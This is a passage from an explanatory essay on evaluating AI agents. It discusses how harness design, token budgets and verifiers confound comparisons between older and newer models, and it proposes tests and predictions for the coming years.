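Comparing the runs' average computation afterwards can also be misleading. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several harnesses, including one that asks the agent to stop and report its difficulties. On ARC-AGI-3, the harnesses with higher scores also used more computation. The extra computation may have raised the scores, but an agent that reaches more levels also has more opportunity to use computation. A fairer test would set several computation limits in advance, the same for every harness, and report success at each.

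### Why are old models hard to test fairly?

Companies often withdraw old models, and outsiders then can't rerun them. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but many of the strongest models of 2023 and 2024 were closed.

Older models could also read much less at once. The original GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, and a larger version had 32,000. A current harness may fill much of the 8,000-token window with instructions and tool descriptions before the work starts. Researchers could restrict the new model to the same window, but they would still have to decide whether to count a longer window as part of the model or part of the set-up.

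A shared harness may also favour one model, because companies train models for particular harnesses. The evidence on this is mixed. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither of those harnesses beat METR's own. *SWE-Serve* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 53 programming tasks. Both solved 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, but in their own companies' harnesses GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8%.

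But *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme mismatch between model and harness on a corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the 39 tasks in a harness called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models in Claude Code and Codex on scientific work and found that neither harness was consistently better.

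An old model may also do badly because nobody has worked out how to use it well in a new harness. According to Arize's *Harnesses have an expiration date*, Claude Code ends a run when the model replies without calling a tool. OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024 often announced a step in one reply and carried it out in the next, so Claude Code would have ended the run before they did the work. A small change to the harness could fix this.

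METR made an adjustment of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, giving o1-preview and o1 a slightly different harness because they struggled with tools. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much the harness can affect results. In a small test on customer-service tasks, GPT-4o tied with the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5 in a harness based on tool calls. In a ReAct loop, GPT-4o scored 27 points lower and came last of three models.

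Researchers could spend equal effort adapting the harness to each model. But if a new model does the adapting, the old model's score will partly reflect the new model's ability. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) deliberately uses strong models to build harnesses for weaker ones.

For open mathematical problems, the main difficulty is that companies publish their successes without their failures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting repeated trials, costs and human interventions, and comparing a team of agents with a single agent given the same total budget.

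*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes the Model, Scaffold and World framework for such claims. It divides an agent's performance among the model, the scaffold (or harness) and the world (roughly, the workspace and the knowledge available to the agent). A theorem search engine, for example, would probably belong to the world. The framework's reporting template covers identity, policy, budget and trace (roughly, what ran, under which rules, with what resources and with what record).

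The paper also audits public reports that AI systems solved open mathematical problems, and finds that the reports omit information needed to separate the model's contribution from its environment's. FrontierMath Erdős is easier to interpret because its main test used the same set-up for every model and counted the failures.

### Which tests have researchers run?

One experiment is to give an old model today's harness and token budget. The best evidence on budget comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which put seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Using ten times as many tokens raised the number of steps completed by up to 59%, but even a 59% gain would have taken GPT-4o only to 2.7 steps.

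The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a later version of AISI's chart, in which GPT-4o levels off early while the newest models keep improving. So a larger budget seems to help newer models more. This is strong evidence that a large budget alone doesn't explain the improvement on this task, although GPT-4o might have done better with a harness designed for it.

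Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified scores for models run in different harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in its worst harness and 53.6% in its best, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its worst harness to its best closed about half of the gap to the newer models' lowest score. These results come from different studies, and some of the newer models' lead may come from memorised fixes.

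Guo and colleagues give scores for three of the four combinations of two models and two sets of tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in SWE-agent and 49.0% in a version with more tools, where Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2%. Opus 4's score in plain SWE-agent is missing. If it were 65%, switching models first would add 31 points, and then adding the tools would add 8. If it were 45%, the switch would add 11 points and the tools 28.

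Hu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, in OpenCode, but its score on bug repairs barely improved. R1 averaged only nine steps per task, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 32. R1 may have been unable to continue, or OpenCode may have ended its runs too early. The researchers also switched off the models' thinking modes, so the study doesn't show what an old model can do with both a new harness and long thinking.

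Newer releases of a harness don't always help either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* tested the same model with 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness. On 50 bug repairs, the success rate did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. These releases were all recent, so the study provides little evidence about how much harnesses have improved since Auto-GPT.

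One experiment would give a new model a single short attempt. Ord's comparison covers an early reasoning model, and WeirdML V2 limits newer ones to five attempts. Brilliantov and colleagues come closer to current coding agents by comparing a model that could only write a program and read its error messages with one that could explore the data and run code freely.

Letting GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 use the computer freely greatly improved their results. Adding elaborate search strategies or teams of agents then brought no significant gain. GLM-5.2 won a medal in 62.5% of competitions with Malena, a simpler harness, compared with 47.1% with the best of the more elaborate harnesses. So new models depend heavily on running code and seeing the results, but they may need little else.

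One experiment would be to run old and new agents on the same open problems, with and without search tools. Nobody seems to have done this. First Proof ruled out looking up the answers but didn't test old models.

There is no direct comparison with the verifier removed either. Brilliantov and colleagues hid the final test scores, so agents had to use their own checks to choose their best submission. When an agent made separate attempts, its choice ranked 6.8 percentile points below its actual best submission. In one long session, the gap was only 1.9 points.

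*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that running tests after the last edit roughly doubled three models' odds of solving a task. But the models chose when to test, and may have tested more often when a repair was going well.

Nadgir and colleagues went outside the trained fields with 19 new tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science. GPT-5 solved 89.5% of them in Codex, and GPT-5.2 solved them all. But the tasks still consist of running code and reporting checkable results. A comparison of old and new agents is still missing for work that people have to judge, such as legal advice.

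### What should happen in the next few years?

The explanations also lead to different predictions, which we can check without rerunning old models. Each row of the table assumes that one explanation accounts for most of the gain and will continue to until about 2029.

| Explanation | Cost of hard tasks | Fields without automatic checks | Small models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
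| A better model | Falls as models need fewer tokens and attempts | Improve soon after programming | Stay behind until their own training improves | An old model matches new ones in their harness and at their budget |
| Longer thinking | Stays high for the newest abilities | Improve where careful reasoning is enough | Catch up once they can use long chains of thought | New models solve much harder tasks without using more tokens |
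| Trial with feedback | Depends on attempts and the price of checks | Lag for years | Catch up early where checks are cheap | Work judged only by people improves as fast as programming |
| More information | Shifts to collecting and maintaining records | Improve where good records exist | Catch up early on well-documented work | Old models stay just as far behind when they get all the relevant documents |
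| Many combinations | Rises steeply with the number of parts in a solution | Hardly improve | Catch up on problems with short hints and cheap checks | Agents need only a few attempts at problems with long hints |

The numbers of tokens and attempts per solved task are better evidence than lower prices, because the price of a fixed level of ability has been falling quickly anyway. If both numbers fall while the tasks get harder, longer thinking and trying many combinations are less likely to be the main causes.

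Researchers could test whether the gains extend beyond programming by giving successive models the same legal or management tasks and the same budget. Experts would grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If progress were as fast in these fields as in programming, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that the gains come from trial with feedback. But companies may train models to judge work in these fields, which would weaken this evidence by giving agents an imperfect automatic check they lacked before.

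How well small models perform depends heavily on how much the harness helps them. Wang and Huang tested models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters on 18 tasks that required them to produce files. In 127 of 357 runs, the model produced none of the required files. This happened in 6% of runs with their own harness, which is designed for small models, and in 69% with mini-SWE-agent, which works well with large ones. Brilliantov and colleagues found that an elaborate harness slightly outperformed Malena only with Gemma 4 31B, which was smaller than the other models they tested, and that the difference could be due to chance.

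A company may not be able to train a small model to work without such a harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model can be able to do every step of a procedure and still be unable to do the whole procedure itself. For example, a small model might be able to remove one matching pair of brackets from an expression, and a harness could keep calling it until none are left. Another model of the same size may not be able to learn the whole process. So even if small models with a harness soon match today's agents, they may still need the harness and its extra calls.
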